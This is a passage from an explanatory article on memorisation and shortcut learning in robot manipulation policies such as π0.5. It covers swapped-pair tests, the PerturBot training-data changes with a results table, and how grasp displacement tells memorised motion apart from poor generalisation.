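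A gentler method is to hide an input only some of the time. Tsagkas and colleagues taught a robot two movements, each with a different object, and then tested it with the pairs swapped. After learning to rotate a carrot and push back a banana, for example, it had to rotate the banana. π0.5 scored 95.8% on the original pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones, including partial credit. It usually chose the right object but made the movement paired with that object in training. The team's own model scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs. During training, they hid its detailed image features half the time, so that it couldn't always guess the movement from an object's appearance. In one scenario, leaving out this step cut the score on swapped pairs from 94% to 58%. Hiding the features was not enough by itself, since a version that processed the movement before the object's location scored only 56%.

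PerturBot, the method that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps all the inputs and changes the training data so that the shortcuts stop working. It makes three changes:

- It adds irrelevant objects to the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, and leaves the recorded action as it was.
- It describes each movement in more detail, including which object the hand grasps and where.
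- It adds pieces of random and failed movements, with new labels for what the arm actually does in them.

The robot had to put a named object into a named container, in 50 layouts that it had not seen in training. The table also gives the results of separate trials, in which the experimenters held up a distracting object or made the gripper close on nothing:

| Training of π0.5 | Success | Reached for the distracting object | Lifted an empty gripper |
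|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

With only 50 layouts, chance could easily explain the difference between 42% and 48%, but not the one between 42% and 84%. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations also left both kinds of mistake almost unchanged, as expected if the new recordings contained the same shortcuts as the old ones. The failed movements are probably important for the empty grasps, since successful demonstrations contain no examples of fingers closing on nothing. However, Liu and colleagues point out that new labels can't create a recovery that nobody recorded.

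Their score for the use of inputs also predicted these mistakes better than the ordinary success rate did. Across 36 trained versions of the policy, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding the mistakes, compared with 0.31 for the success rate.

### Memorisation or poor generalisation?

One could object that "memorisation" is the wrong word for these failures. Every learned policy does worse in situations that differ enough from its training, so a low score after the objects move may only mean that the policy is bad at judging new positions, not that it has memorised the old ones.

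Some of the evidence supports this objection. None of these policies stores a literal list of actions, as the Brute did. Such a list would work equally well without camera images, but when Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black ones, success fell to nearly zero. This doesn't show that the policies were using the images to locate objects, since a black image is very unlike anything in the training data. However, the real arm in Grant and colleagues' study did go to the moved object when they did not alter its network. And π0.5 still succeeded some of the time when Zhou and colleagues moved an object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, a distance at which OpenVLA and π0 always failed.

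The arm's path can show whether a policy is repeating a memorised motion, which success rates can't. Suppose the cup is moved ten centimetres to the left. If the grasp moves six centimetres to the left, S is 0.6, and the policy has responded to the change but not corrected for it fully. If the grasp doesn't move at all, S is 0. Both attempts miss by more than the 1-centimetre margin, so a benchmark that counts only successes gives them the same score. "Poor generalisation" accurately describes the first attempt. It is also true of the second, but it leaves out that the arm repeated a motion from training.

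By this standard, "memorised" fairly describes the arms that reached for removed objects and the policy that picked up soup in the place of salad dressing. It has not been shown to describe every zero score in LIBERO-PRO, because Zhou and colleagues didn't report how far the grasp moved in each failed attempt.

The distinction also affects what a designer should do next. If S is close to 0, the policy needs training data in which the cup's position matters. If S is 0.85, the policy already follows the cup but misses by 1.5 centimetres after a 10-centimetre move, so a sharper camera image or a second image taken just before the grasp might be enough.
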